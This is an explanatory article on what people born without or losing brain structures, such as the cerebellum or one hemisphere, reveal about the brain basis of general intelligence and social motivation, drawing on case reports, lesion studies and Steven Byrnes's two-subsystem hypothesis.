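# Brain structures people can lack while keeping general intelligence and social motivation

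## What missing brain tissue can and cannot show

Some people are born without a part of the brain, and others lose one to a stroke, an infection or an operation. Neurologists call the failure of a structure to form before birth agenesis, and they call damage to a region, or its removal, a lesion. People with missing or damaged tissue have been a main source of evidence about what the parts of the brain do since the nineteenth century, when Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke traced specific language problems to specific brain injuries.

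The size of the loss does not reliably predict its effects. A person can lack the whole cerebellum, the large structure at the back of the skull, and still hold a job. A much smaller injury behind the forehead can leave a person with a normal IQ but no concern for other people. Which structures does a person need to think and learn well, and which do they need to want company, approval and the good of others? The answer also matters to some AI safety researchers, because engineers who copied the brain's principles might reproduce its ability to think without its capacity to care about others.

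### The main structures

The two cerebral hemispheres fill most of the skull. A folded sheet of cortex covers them, and several smaller structures lie buried inside.

| Structure | Where it lies | Usual description of its role |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | Outer sheet of both hemispheres | Perception, language, planning, deliberate movement |
| Corpus callosum | Thick band of fibers between the hemispheres | Carrying signals from one side to the other |
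| Hippocampus | Inner side of each temporal lobe, behind the temples | Forming memories of events; finding one's way |
| Amygdala | Just in front of each hippocampus | Fear; drawing attention to what matters, such as eyes and faces |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Lower middle part of the frontal lobes | Weighing the value of options |
| Medial frontal cortex | Inner faces of the frontal lobes | Starting actions and sustaining effort |
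| Insula | Cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes | Sensing the state of the body |
| Basal ganglia, including the striatum | Deep inside the hemispheres | Selecting actions; learning from reward |
| Cerebellum | Behind the brainstem | Timing and coordinating movement |
| Hypothalamus | Base of the brain, above the pituitary gland | Hunger, thirst, body temperature, hormones |
| Brainstem | Stalk between the brain and the spinal cord | Breathing, wakefulness, reflexes |

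The cortex and striatum together make up about 80 percent of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 percent, according to *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026). The hypothalamus and brainstem are part of the remaining 10 percent or so.

The roles in the table are shorthand. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) list proposed roles for the hippocampus alone that include several kinds of memory, navigation, imagining scenes and creative thinking. They suspect that one underlying computation serves all of these and that each research field has described the aspect its own methods reveal.

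### General intelligence and IQ

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and plan across many kinds of problem. The American Psychological Association's 1995 description, reproduced in *Intelligence as a Developing Function*, also includes adapting to one's surroundings. In that description, a person's intellectual performance varies across occasions and domains.

IQ tests sample part of this ability, typically through vocabulary, analogies, spatial problems, puzzles, and measures of working memory and speed. *Critical Thinking*, an article on intelligence and real-world problems, points out that the scores predict school performance, income and job prestige but can reflect only what is on the test.

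Tests can miss impairments caused by frontal lobe damage. In *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, Chau, Law and colleagues (2025) review patients with injuries that reach the frontal pole, the foremost tip of the brain. Shallice and Burgess examined three of these patients, who scored above 112 on both the verbal and performance halves of a standard IQ test, where the average is 100. But the three did badly when they had to divide their time among six small tasks in an order of their own choosing, or run errands in a real shopping area. An architect with similar damage scored average or better on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire. Eighteen other patients generally solved a well-structured tower puzzle normally but planned poorly when asked to arrange a trip for an imaginary couple within cost and time limits.

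Either other tissue easily compensates for the loss of the frontal pole, or the standard tests don't detect what the patients have lost. Chau and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. The architect's retirement supports their view, because he could have gone on designing if other tissue had fully compensated.

*Hebb and Cattell*, a history of intelligence research, describes the case of K.M., a 27-year-old man whose surgeon removed both frontal lobes to treat epilepsy. His IQ rose from 83 before the operation to 94 after. Relief from seizures and practice at the tests may explain the gain. Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield, who reported the case, concluded that the available tests could not show what frontal damage does to intelligence. They proposed studying how patients learn in social situations and organize their own affairs.

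Damage to a particular network of frontal and parietal regions predicts a fall in general intelligence, according to *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*. A normal IQ score after an injury is therefore good evidence that abstract reasoning survived, but only weak evidence that the person can manage daily life.

### Wanting company and understanding people

Social motivation is the desire for company, for approval and for others to do well. *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism* (Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues, 2012) divides much of it into three measurable parts: attending to people before objects, seeking and enjoying contact, and working to maintain relationships. Concern for others' welfare should be considered separately, because a person may crave company but care little about the people they spend time with.

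Social cognition is the skill of working out what others think, feel and intend. A person can have this skill but lack social motivation. In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes describes knowing a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood people and made elaborate, successful plans. He writes that such people can answer questions about honor or justice correctly but feel no pull to act on the answers. Personal acquaintance is weak evidence, though clinical cases of the same pattern exist.

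Motivation is harder to measure than skill, because observers have to infer it from behavior. Chevallier and colleagues argue that in autism, reduced social motivation comes first and hinders the development of social skill. Jaswal and Akhtar (2019), in *Being vs appearing socially uninterested*, object that autistic people may express social interest in unusual ways that others fail to recognize. Behavior can also be misleading in schizophrenia. *Psychological Dimensions Relevant to Motivation and Pleasure in Schizophrenia* reports that people with the illness want connection about as much as anyone else, by their own account, but set fewer social goals and spend more time alone. A patient who sits alone after a brain injury may have stopped wanting company, or may still want it but be unable to seek it.

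Particular wants rest on innate drives, which are reactions built in by the genome that make some things rewarding or unpleasant in themselves. Hunger comes directly from an innate drive, but wanting to get out of debt grows out of innate drives and years of learning, because nobody is born with the concept of debt. In an AI trained by trial and error, the counterpart is the reward function, a rule supplied by engineers that scores what happens to the system and so shapes what it comes to pursue.

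### What a case can refute

One person who has an ability but lacks a brain structure refutes the claim that nobody can have that ability without that structure, however unusual that person may be. The refutation fails if some of the tissue survives and still works, or if the test was too coarse to detect a loss of the ability. If other tissue has taken over the work of the missing part, which is called compensation, the claim is still false, but the structure may well do that work in everyone who has one.

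When someone loses an ability after brain damage, the loss is weaker evidence of what the damaged tissue did than it seems. The best-known case is H.M., who had the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including most of the hippocampus, surgically removed. The psychologist Brenda Milner and her colleagues found that he had severe trouble forming new memories, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. Genon and colleagues value such evidence because the damage precedes the deficit, a sequence that brain scans of healthy people cannot provide. They add that the injuries are not randomly assigned, so earlier illness may explain part of the deficit. It is also uncertain where in the brain the lost function was located. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* reports that damage outside the hippocampus can also cause amnesia, apparently by disrupting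 a network that includes the hippocampus.

Researchers learn more by comparing abilities. A lesion that impairs one ability and spares another shows a dissociation, but the impaired ability may only have been the more demanding of the two. *Methods matter* defines a double dissociation as one that adds a lesion elsewhere with the reverse effect. For example, damage to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, typically impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs comprehension. Difficulty alone cannot explain both. For intelligence and social motivation, the two halves are patients who reason well but have stopped caring and people with severe intellectual disability who seek out company and affection. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that critics object to inferring separate abilities from double dissociations because the inference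 assumes a mind made of separable modules, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

### Age, extent and selection

The age at which a person loses a structure affects what the case can show. In agenesis, the structure never forms, and the rest of the brain develops without it. Such a case shows what a brain can become without the structure but reveals little about what the structure does in other people. Damage in adulthood shows what a mature brain depends on, although the patient keeps much of what they learned earlier. For example, someone who stops feeling concern at forty still knows the rules of politeness. Surgery in childhood falls in between. It usually follows years of epilepsy, so the removed tissue was already working badly, and its functions may have moved before the operation. Epilepsy is also harmful in itself. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke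 on language* attributes to epilepsy a large part of the language difficulties of children who had strokes around birth.

Partial damage can be worse than complete loss. In *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) built a computer model that was given one of five words and had to repeat it, using either a preferred system or a less practiced alternative. When they disconnected the preferred system completely, the model switched to the alternative and learned to use it. When they partially damaged both systems, performance suffered far more over the long run because the model could not settle on either one. Although this was a simulation of a very simple task, it gives a reason to expect that a person with a malfunctioning structure may sometimes fare worse than one who never had it.

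Published cases are not a representative sample. A man who lacks a structure and lives an ordinary life may never have a brain scan, and an infant whose brain failed to form in several places may die before anyone can test intelligence. Doctors write up the cases that surprise them, so the published record can show that an outcome is possible but reveals little about how common it is. Larger samples help, and modern lesion studies often include hundreds of stroke patients, but there may be only a handful of reported cases in which a major structure is completely absent. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* warns that when a few dissimilar people are averaged, the mean may describe none of them.

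### Dispensable tissue and dispensable computation

In most adults, the left hemisphere handles most sentence comprehension, while the right handles emotional prosody, the tone of voice that conveys whether a speaker is happy or angry. In *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2024) compared thirteen people who had lost a large area of left cortex to a stroke around birth with eleven of their healthy siblings. In the scanner, participants heard short descriptions, such as one that called an elephant a large gray animal, and pressed a button when the description was correct. The stroke group scored 95.2 percent and the siblings 97.5 percent, which was not a reliable difference. The two groups also did about equally well at judging emotion from tone of voice.

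These people thus did not need the left-hemisphere tissue, at least for simple sentences, though the tasks were too easy to show the limits of anyone's ability. They still needed the computation, which the right hemisphere carried out in regions that mirror the usual language areas on the left. The right hemisphere also kept sentence and emotion processing apart. Martin and colleagues flipped the siblings' sentence maps from left to right to estimate how much the two would overlap if language simply moved to the other hemisphere, and the actual overlap in the stroke group was smaller.

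Genon and colleagues distinguish a behavioral function, which is an ability that psychologists can name, such as understanding speech, from an operation-function, which is the computation that a region contributes to it. An ability can survive after a region is lost because other tissue performs the same computation, as seems to have happened here, or because the person reaches the same result by a different computation. For example, a reader who can no longer recognize whole words may still sound them out from their spelling. Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different systems produce the same output. Both explanations must be ruled out before a case suggests that the ability never needed the computation.

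Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the right hemisphere could take over language because it already had the capacity. In scans of healthy people, it is active during language tasks, though less than the left, and injuries to it around birth can also impair language. On their view, the brain can strengthen what a region could already do but never gives it a new kind of function, so not all tissue can compensate for what is missing. Compensation also becomes less likely with age. Fewer than 24 percent of adults with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, recover fully within 18 months of a stroke.

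### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes has proposed dividing the brain into two subsystems, which bears on which losses should affect intelligence and which should affect caring. His Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, more than 90 percent of the brain by volume. He thinks these parts produce useless output at first and become useful only through learning, though the genome supplies their learning rules and large-scale wiring. His Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It holds the innate drives and reflexes, and it sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a human's may learn in similar ways but end up with different interests because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social standing.

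This is a hypothesis. Byrnes supports it by citing the broad similarity of cortical tissue across areas and evidence that structures below the cortex control most of what newborns do. He expects minor exceptions and is unsure how many neuroscientists would agree, though Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a sympathetic account.

Losing part of the Learning Subsystem should therefore deprive a person of knowledge, skill or a way of learning, but leave the innate drives in place. If the loss comes early, other tissue with a similar learning rule and suitable connections may acquire much of the missing skill. Damage to a drive circuit in the Steering Subsystem should change what the person wants but leave most of their knowledge intact. Other tissue should not be able to relearn the drive, because the drive was not learned from experience.

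That last kind of case will be rare, because the circuits for breathing and wakefulness are nearby, and large injuries there are fatal. Byrnes also suspects that a young brain needs innate curiosity, and perhaps an innate pull toward faces and speech, to learn the right things, so damage to those drives early in life could stunt intelligence as well.

The hypothesis can accommodate people who stop caring about others after damage to the cortex. The hypothalamus and brainstem have no direct access to learned concepts, so a drive to help a friend can act only if the cortex somehow signals that the friend is in trouble. If damage destroys the cortical circuits that send this signal, the drive survives but nothing triggers it. Because the hypothesis allows caring to either survive cortical damage or disappear, these patients cannot show whether it is true. Children with almost no cortex provide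 a better test, because the hypothesis predicts that they should still show pleasure and distress. If losing part of the Learning Subsystem abolished a reaction that needs no learning, such as a newborn's liking for sugar, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes.

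## Life without a cerebellum

The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, put the number at more than 50 billion, over twice as many as in the cerebral cortex. Ma, Baetens and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-talented butterfly*, give a ratio of about four to one. Most of these neurons are tiny, so they take up little room. A handful of people have no cerebellum, or almost none, and some of them live on their own, hold jobs or marry.

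### What the circuit does

The cerebellum repeats one small circuit throughout its cortex. Incoming fibers carry signals about what the body and the rest of the brain are doing. Small neurons called granule cells spread those signals across the Purkinje cells, large neurons that exist only in the cerebellum. Purkinje cells inhibit the deep nuclei, the clusters of neurons through which the cerebellum sends its output. Each Purkinje cell also receives one powerful input from the brainstem. In the theory that grew out of work by David Marr, James Albus and Masao Ito around 1970, this input arrives when the output was wrong and changes the strength of the connections that were active just beforehand, so the cell responds differently the next time.

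Such a circuit is useful because feedback from the body is slow. Someone who reaches for a cup and waits to feel whether the hand is off course will correct the movement too late. Fiez and Stoodley describe two kinds of learned model that could avoid this delay. A forward model takes a copy of the command to the muscles and predicts the resulting movement and sensations. An inverse model starts from the desired movement and computes the command that would produce it. Fiez and Stoodley think the cerebellum may do something similar for language, such as predicting what a speaker will say next in a noisy bar.

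Byrnes's simpler proposal is that the cerebellum receives signals from all over the nervous system, learns to predict each one, and sends the same signal itself a fraction of a second early. Humans have about 15 million Purkinje cells. If about 50 of them share each prediction, as in mice, the human cerebellum could hold roughly 300,000 predictors. Byrnes has not tested the idea in simulations, and he presents the number as a guess.

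In either version, a person without a cerebellum should be slow and clumsy in movement, and perhaps in thought, but not lack knowledge or desires. Jeremy Schmahmann, a Harvard neurologist who has spent his career studying the cerebellum, has a similar view of what it does. "It doesn't make things. It makes things better," he says in KPBS's *A Man's Incomplete Brain Reveals Cerebellum's Role in Thought And Emotion* (2015).

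### Three people

A Chinese woman went to hospital at 24 with dizziness, a month of nausea and vomiting, and lifelong unsteadiness when walking. CT and MRI scans showed no cerebellar tissue, as Yu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (2014). She had first stood unaided at 4 and walked at 7, and she had never run or jumped. Nobody could understand her speech until she was 6, and she did not go to school. Yu and colleagues describe her mental impairment as mild, and some of it may be due to her lack of schooling. She was married and had a daughter.

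*Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with what appears to be the same woman at age 26. One tested eyeblink conditioning, in which a signal such as a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye. Most people soon learn to blink in time for the puff, but she could not learn it in a week of intensive training. When asked to reproduce time intervals, she also made those under a second too long and those lasting seconds too short. If the prediction theory is right, the cerebellum normally produces responses like a well-timed blink, and no other part of her brain had taken over that job in 26 years.

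Jonathan Keleher, an American who was 33 in 2015, sat up, walked and talked late. Doctors did not know why until a scan at age 5 showed an empty space where his cerebellum should have been. His gait is slightly awkward, his speech is distinctive and he can't balance on a bicycle. He got a driver's license but wrecked his father's car at a busy intersection, where he could not keep track of everything happening around him, and he no longer drives. He lives on his own and has an office job.

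Neither of the two broadcast reports on Keleher gives an IQ score. In NHPR's *Clues To Autism, Schizophrenia Emerge From Cerebellum Research* (2015), he says he is good at routine and at meeting people, and the reporter adds that he is weak at strategy and abstract thinking. Janet Sherman, a neuropsychologist who had followed him since he was 15, had him copy a complicated line drawing. At age 19, he left out many lines, misplaced others and scored 12 out of 36. At age 30, after years of practice with other spatial tasks and video games, he scored 30 out of 36. Sherman attributes the improvement to strategies he found for working around his limitations.

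Keleher's social motivation seems strong, although he seems weak in some of the skills that usually go with it. "I've always been more into people than anything else," he told the reporter. But his family had to teach him how to behave in social situations and how to show emotion, which other children pick up without lessons. His sister says he is a great listener but rarely gets into the deeper kind of conversation that close friendships and romances depend on, and he agrees.

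*Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) describes the third person, a girl followed from age 5 to 15. A CT scan after her first seizure, at 21 months, revealed the missing cerebellum, and a later MRI showed several remnants. She walked at 3, after surgery for club feet. She spoke her first words at six or seven months, but her language then fell behind and her speech was slurred. At 5 she had great trouble planning and holding back responses, but the examiners noted her "very high relational ability."

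Her nonverbal IQ was 73 at age 5, 65 at 8, 71 at 11 and 52 at 15. Her mental age on the test also fell between 11 and 15, so she did worse at 15 than at 11, whereas a falling IQ alone can mean only that a child is learning more slowly than others of the same age. She had social problems and anxiety by 11. At 15 she had symptoms involving mood, attention, aggression and self-control, and she cooperated too poorly to finish the tests, so the last IQ score may be too low. She was still in school, with a teaching aide, so her case provides no evidence about the ability to work.

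The cerebellum may not account for all of this. Parts of the girl's cerebral cortex had formed with too many small folds, including regions around the language areas on both sides. She had inherited a rare variant of the gene *CSMD1* from each parent. Researchers have linked this gene to several psychiatric conditions, but the effect of her variants is uncertain. She also had epilepsy, for which she took several drugs, and by 15 she was taking an antipsychotic too. Costanzo and colleagues think these factors may have acted together.

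Something other than the amount of missing cerebellum must explain much of the difference in impairment between patients. A handbook entry, *Cerebellar Agenesis*, reports that the impairments seem to depend on how early the loss occurs, where it is and how much tissue is missing. But the girl had more cerebellar tissue than the Chinese woman, who had none and whose impairment was mild. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a man of 61 with severe cognitive impairment and a woman of 26 with mild cognitive impairment, though both had only a small remnant of the cerebellum and normal brain structure above it.

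### The charge of myth-making

According to Fiez and Stoodley, every well-studied person without a cerebellum showed evidence of both motor and cognitive impairment, such as late walking, slurred speech, delayed language, low intelligence or poor results at school. Stories of people living normally without one have irritated specialists for decades, and Fiez and Stoodley include them in a list of ten myths and misunderstandings about the cerebellum.

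An older dispute concerned H.C., a man who died in London in 1939 at age 76. Anatomists found by chance that his cerebellum consisted of one small nodule, and a story spread that he had moved normally. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein dismissed the story as medical myth-making because he could find no evidence of how H.C. had moved. In *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, Boyd later published records from a family folder. H.C.'s death certificate listed him as a manual laborer. A neurologist who examined him in old age described a simple man with slow, slurred speech, limited general knowledge and no "emotional defect." He could get around unaided and look after himself. The records support Boyd's claim that H.C. had been able to work, but they don't show that his movement or intellect was normal.

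Healthy people seldom have brain scans, so the impairments could be a product of selection. Cases discovered by chance help test this. H.C. is one, and another is a 38-year-old whose missing cerebellum was found only at autopsy. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) lists the 38-year-old as having a cognitive delay but otherwise functioning normally. Both people showed signs of limitation, which suggests that Fiez and Stoodley are right about the general pattern.

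Costanzo and colleagues cite two possible exceptions: a 22-year-old man who had trouble only with movement and whose neuropsychological development was typical, and a 58-year-old woman with almost no cerebellum and no intellectual disability. Fiez and Stoodley would probably reply that a normal test score does not prove normal ability. Patients may get by with other neural systems and deliberate strategies, yet still learn slowly or be unable to perform at their best. Test designers have also mostly had the cerebral cortex in mind.

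The objection shows that the cerebellum makes a difference to thinking, but not that thinking requires one, because an ability can develop late and work less well without being absent. Keleher was slow to learn how to copy a figure, but he learned. Fiez and Stoodley themselves compare the cerebellum to a supporting actor, and they point out that damage to it causes a loss of coordination and timing, not paralysis or aphasia.

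### Damage before birth, in childhood and in adulthood

By comparison, people who lose part of a working cerebellum can develop problems with thinking and emotion. In 1998 Schmahmann published a study of 20 patients whose disease was limited to the cerebellum, according to Conquer Chiari, a patients' charity. He named their pattern of symptoms the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. *Disorders of the Cerebellum* defines it as impaired planning, spatial ability and language, together with emotional changes that range from blunting and depression to disinhibition and psychotic features. Schmahmann attributes the syndrome to "dysmetria of thought." Neurologists use "dysmetria" for movements that overshoot or fall short of their target, and he thinks thoughts and emotions can go wrong in a similar way.

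Most of the evidence suggests that cerebellar damage is more disruptive early in life than late, although comparing these patients with the good-humored Keleher, who never had a cerebellum, suggests the opposite. Olson, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Development of social cognition*, reviewed studies of cerebellar damage at different ages and found dramatic social impairment after damage before birth, strong impairment after damage in childhood, and mild, inconsistent effects in adults. In one study of 35 very premature children with bleeding in the cerebellum, 34 percent had social deficits and 37 percent had abnormal results on a screening test for autism. Adults with cerebellar damage did worse than healthy people on some tests of inferring others' mental states and equally well on others. Olson and colleagues add that the syndrome Schmahmann described is still controversial because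 doctors rarely see it.

Olson and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum matters most for social development early in life. A child constantly predicts how people will react, and the errors help to build a model of the social world, which the cerebral cortex then stores. An adult who loses the cerebellum keeps the stored model. Some evidence from mice supports this explanation. When experimenters disrupted the output of one cerebellar region in young mice, the animals had less interest in other mice as adults, while the same disruption in adulthood had no such effect. Olson and colleagues concede that the human pattern may have more mundane causes. Children's lesions may be larger or may cut more of the wiring to the cerebrum, and the tests for adults may be too crude. Many of the children damaged before birth were also extremely premature, which can harm the rest of the brain.

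Still, a sudden loss can severely disrupt emotions for a while. About a quarter of children who have a tumor removed from the area around the cerebellum and brainstem stop speaking for up to six months, and their moods and social behavior change sharply. After operations on the middle part of the cerebellum, five children in one series became irritable and avoided touch and eye contact. Four returned to normal within weeks, but the fifth, a 9-year-old girl, still showed limited empathy after her other autistic symptoms had eased.

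Losing the cerebellum abruptly can be very disruptive, yet some people who never had one are calm and friendly. One plausible reason is that a brain that developed with cerebellar signals relies on them, while one that developed without them has learned to work differently. Movement shows a similar pattern. Radiopaedia's *Cerebellar agenesis* notes that coordination problems can be milder in people born without the structure than in people who damage it later. Surgery also brings swelling and sometimes radiation, and families notice a change in a child more readily than a trait that was always there.

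Case reports from 2025 and 2026 do little to settle the matter. Ramsewak and Lodhi (2025), in *The Forgotten Functions of the Hindbrain*, attribute sudden confusion and aggression in a woman of 80 to the syndrome. However, she had a previous diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and the only cerebellar damage they report is a small, old stroke, which is a poor explanation for a sudden change. Yoshioka, Higaki and Iwata, in *Persistent executive, visuospatial, and conceptual deficits after right posterior cerebellar infarction*, describe lasting problems with planning, spatial ability and concepts after a stroke, so the effects in adults are not always brief. *The neural underpinnings of cognitive and postural profile of a young adult* follows a man of 41 whose cerebellum had probably been shrunken since birth and whose attention and planning were getting worse. In contrast, the man of 48 in *Learning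 to live without the cerebellum* (2015) had severe cognitive and emotional delays when he was young, but they improved over the years.

### Thinking and wanting company

The best evidence that intelligence doesn't require a cerebellum may be a 55-year-old accountant who saw doctors about back pain. Leck and Pickett report that she had been diagnosed with cerebral palsy at age 2 but had never had a brain scan until an MRI showed that she had no cerebellum. She had fallen and broken bones many times, and her speech was flat and slurred. Their other patient, a 70-year-old retired mechanic, had left school after fifth grade and spoke with great difficulty, but he too had practiced a skilled trade. Their letter gives no IQ scores for either patient, but accountancy requires years of learning and a good deal of abstract reasoning.

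So a person with no cerebellum can learn, reason and plan well enough for skilled work. It is unclear whether anyone can do as well without a cerebellum as they would have with one, but the frequency of delays and low scores suggests that most cannot. The only ability that seems to disappear completely, at least in the Chinese woman, is precisely timed learning, such as eyeblink conditioning.

In an experiment that Olson and colleagues describe, mice lost their usual preference for spending time near another mouse when researchers switched off a pathway from the cerebellum's deep nuclei to the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine in the brain's reward system. This result suggests that losing the cerebellum could reduce social motivation, yet Keleher is sociable without one. The simplest reading is that the pathway influences how rewarding company is in a brain that has it, but that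 a human brain can develop the desire for company without it. One would also expect this from Byrnes's division of the brain, which places the cerebellum in the Learning Subsystem.

Social trouble is common in people without a cerebellum, but Keleher's case shows that it is not inevitable. Schmahmann and his colleagues examined two children with near-complete agenesis who had obsessive rituals and difficulty understanding social cues. A Russian study of children with missing or malformed cerebellums found many of them indifferent or hostile to people other than their mothers. Damage elsewhere in the brain may account for some of these children's social trouble. Keleher's case is less informative about concern for other people's welfare, because his sister's remark that he listens well is thin evidence of it.

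## Missing a hemisphere, a lobe or much of the brain's volume

Some people who have lost half of their cerebral cortex score near the average on IQ tests, make small talk and laugh at other people's jokes, while others never learn to live on their own. Most of these people had surgery to remove or disconnect one hemisphere because drugs could not control their epilepsy. Others had a stroke before or soon after birth. The most extreme claims concern hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain that presses the tissue outward against the skull.

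### What surgeons remove and what they leave

In an anatomical hemispherectomy, the surgeon removes one cerebral hemisphere, often along with the structures deep inside it. In a functional hemispherectomy, the surgeon removes part of the hemisphere and cuts every connection between the rest of it and the healthy side (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021, *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral Hemisphere*). A hemispherotomy removes less tissue still and relies mainly on cutting connections.

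The patient keeps the other hemisphere, including its hippocampus, amygdala and basal ganglia, along with the brainstem, the cerebellum and usually the hypothalamus. The operation therefore removes nearly half of what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem but leaves most of the Steering Subsystem, where he places the innate drives.

A hemisphere can stay alive after surgeons disconnect it from the rest of the brain. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes scans of two patients whose disconnected right hemispheres remained in the skull. Blood flow in the disconnected hemisphere was about 37 percent of the healthy average in one patient and 76 percent in the other. Both hemispheres still had organized networks of activity, but that activity no longer rose and fell with activity in the left hemisphere, which has to function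 without them.

Several conditions lead to the operation. Rasmussen's encephalitis is a rare inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere, usually in a child who had been developing normally. In cortical dysplasia, part of the cortex forms abnormally before birth. In hemimegalencephaly, one whole hemisphere is malformed and too large. A stroke around the time of birth can also leave a hemisphere scarred and prone to seizures.

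Many patients have serious problems before surgery. *Modified hemispherectomy for infantile hemiparesis and epilepsy* reports on 43 patients aged 7 to 22, of whom 37 were impulsive, aggressive or irritable before the operation. Some had ten seizures a day. A patient who has trouble with other people after the operation may have had the same trouble, or worse, before it.

### Intelligence before and after surgery

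On average, the operation changes intelligence less than one might expect, largely because the disease has already done so much damage. *Cognitive performance in distinct groups of children undergoing epilepsy surgery* reports that among 203 children who had various operations to remove brain tissue for epilepsy, a child's cognitive score before surgery strongly predicted the score afterwards. Studies of hemispherectomy alone have found similar results. In 2003 Devlin and colleagues found no large decline in 33 patients, most of them young children, according to *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. In a 2024 series of 44 patients, which *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* summarizes, 64 percent had stable cognitive function after surgery and 68 percent were free of seizures at their last follow-up.

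A stable score can still be very low. Many of the children in Devlin's study had severe delays before surgery, and delays were more common in children who had had seizures for longer. Branwen also cites a 2013 study by Moosa and colleagues in which only 5 of 24 adults with a hemispherectomy had paid work.

The underlying disease explains much of the difference between patients. *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly* reports that in earlier studies 70 to 92 percent of patients with hemimegalencephaly had moderate or severe intellectual disability long after surgery. Patients seemed to do better if their seizures stopped, if their epilepsy had been brief and if the other hemisphere had no malformations. Patients whose other hemisphere is malformed are poor evidence of what one healthy hemisphere can do.

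*Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports a wide range of outcomes in 23 patients. Six had cognitive impairment so severe that they could not take part in ordinary social life. Most of the six had been badly impaired before the operation, one by a head injury and another by ten years of uncontrolled epilepsy. The other 17 could attend a normal school or one adapted to their physical disability, and two of them finished university and got driver's licenses. The surgeons had no test scores from before and after, so they could not say how much the operation itself had changed the patients.

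The effect of age at surgery is hard to isolate because the babies who need surgery soonest often have the worst disease. Early surgery spares a child years of seizures and gives the remaining hemisphere longer to adapt, and *Cognitive performance* cites a study of infants with severe epilepsy in which those who had surgery before their first birthday gained the most. But among four adults whom Kliemann and colleagues tested, the man with the lowest IQ, 80, had surgery at three months. He was born with malformed cortex and had seizures from birth. The man with the highest IQ, 105, had surgery at 20 years. His seizures didn't start until he was 11, by which time he had learned to talk, read and get along with other children.

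Losing the left hemisphere is a harder problem because it usually handles language. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, summarize a Paris study of six children who lost the use of it between the ages of 4 and 8. Four of them already had aphasia. As the right hemisphere took over language, their verbal comprehension scores returned to the normal range over three to eight years. *The role of early immunotherapy*, apparently describing the same children, counts any verbal IQ above 70 as normal, a low threshold given that the average is 100. The children remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing statements.

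Even an adult can do well with one hemisphere. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood*, describe a middle-aged man who had a functional hemispherectomy after a massive stroke. Six years later, they called him high-functioning. In his remaining hemisphere, activity in different large networks was more closely linked than in 20 healthy people, perhaps because the networks had to share functions. Because he had grown up with two hemispheres, his case shows that one can sustain an adult's abilities, but not that he could have acquired them all with only one.

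### Social life with one hemisphere

Damage to the right hemisphere impairs the ability to recognize emotion in faces and voices more often than damage to the left does. Some researchers have concluded that the right hemisphere is necessary for nonverbal emotional communication. Kliemann and colleagues tested this idea with four adults, three of whom had lost the right hemisphere. The last two columns of the table give their scores in standard deviations above or below the general population average.

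| Hemisphere lost | Cause | Age at surgery | IQ | Reasoning about emotions | Self-rated empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Cortical dysplasia | 3 months | 80 | −0.38 | +1.64 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 20 years | 105 | +0.57 | +2.24 |
| Right | Stroke around birth | 15 years | 96 | −0.16 | −1.15 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 6 years | 95 | −0.66 | −0.27 |

All four reasoned about emotions normally and scored in the normal range at perceiving them. The empathy questionnaire is closer to a measure of social motivation, the drive to understand and respond to what others feel. Two of the people without a right hemisphere rated themselves unusually high on it. These ratings could be too high, because people who misread others may not notice that they do. But someone who had stopped caring about other people would have little reason to describe themselves this way.

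The researchers had favorable impressions of the four, who made small talk, followed instructions and laughed at the experimenters' jokes. Apart from weakness on one side of the body, they could have passed unnoticed in a short meeting. Yet all four described some difficulty in everyday social life, such as having few friends or struggling to interpret nonverbal signals. A laboratory visit, with friendly staff and clear tasks, is less demanding than a party or a workplace. Nobody directly measured how much the four wanted company. Trouble with nonverbal signals is a problem of skill, and having few friends could result from that trouble, or from disability and a childhood of illness, without any loss of the wish for company.

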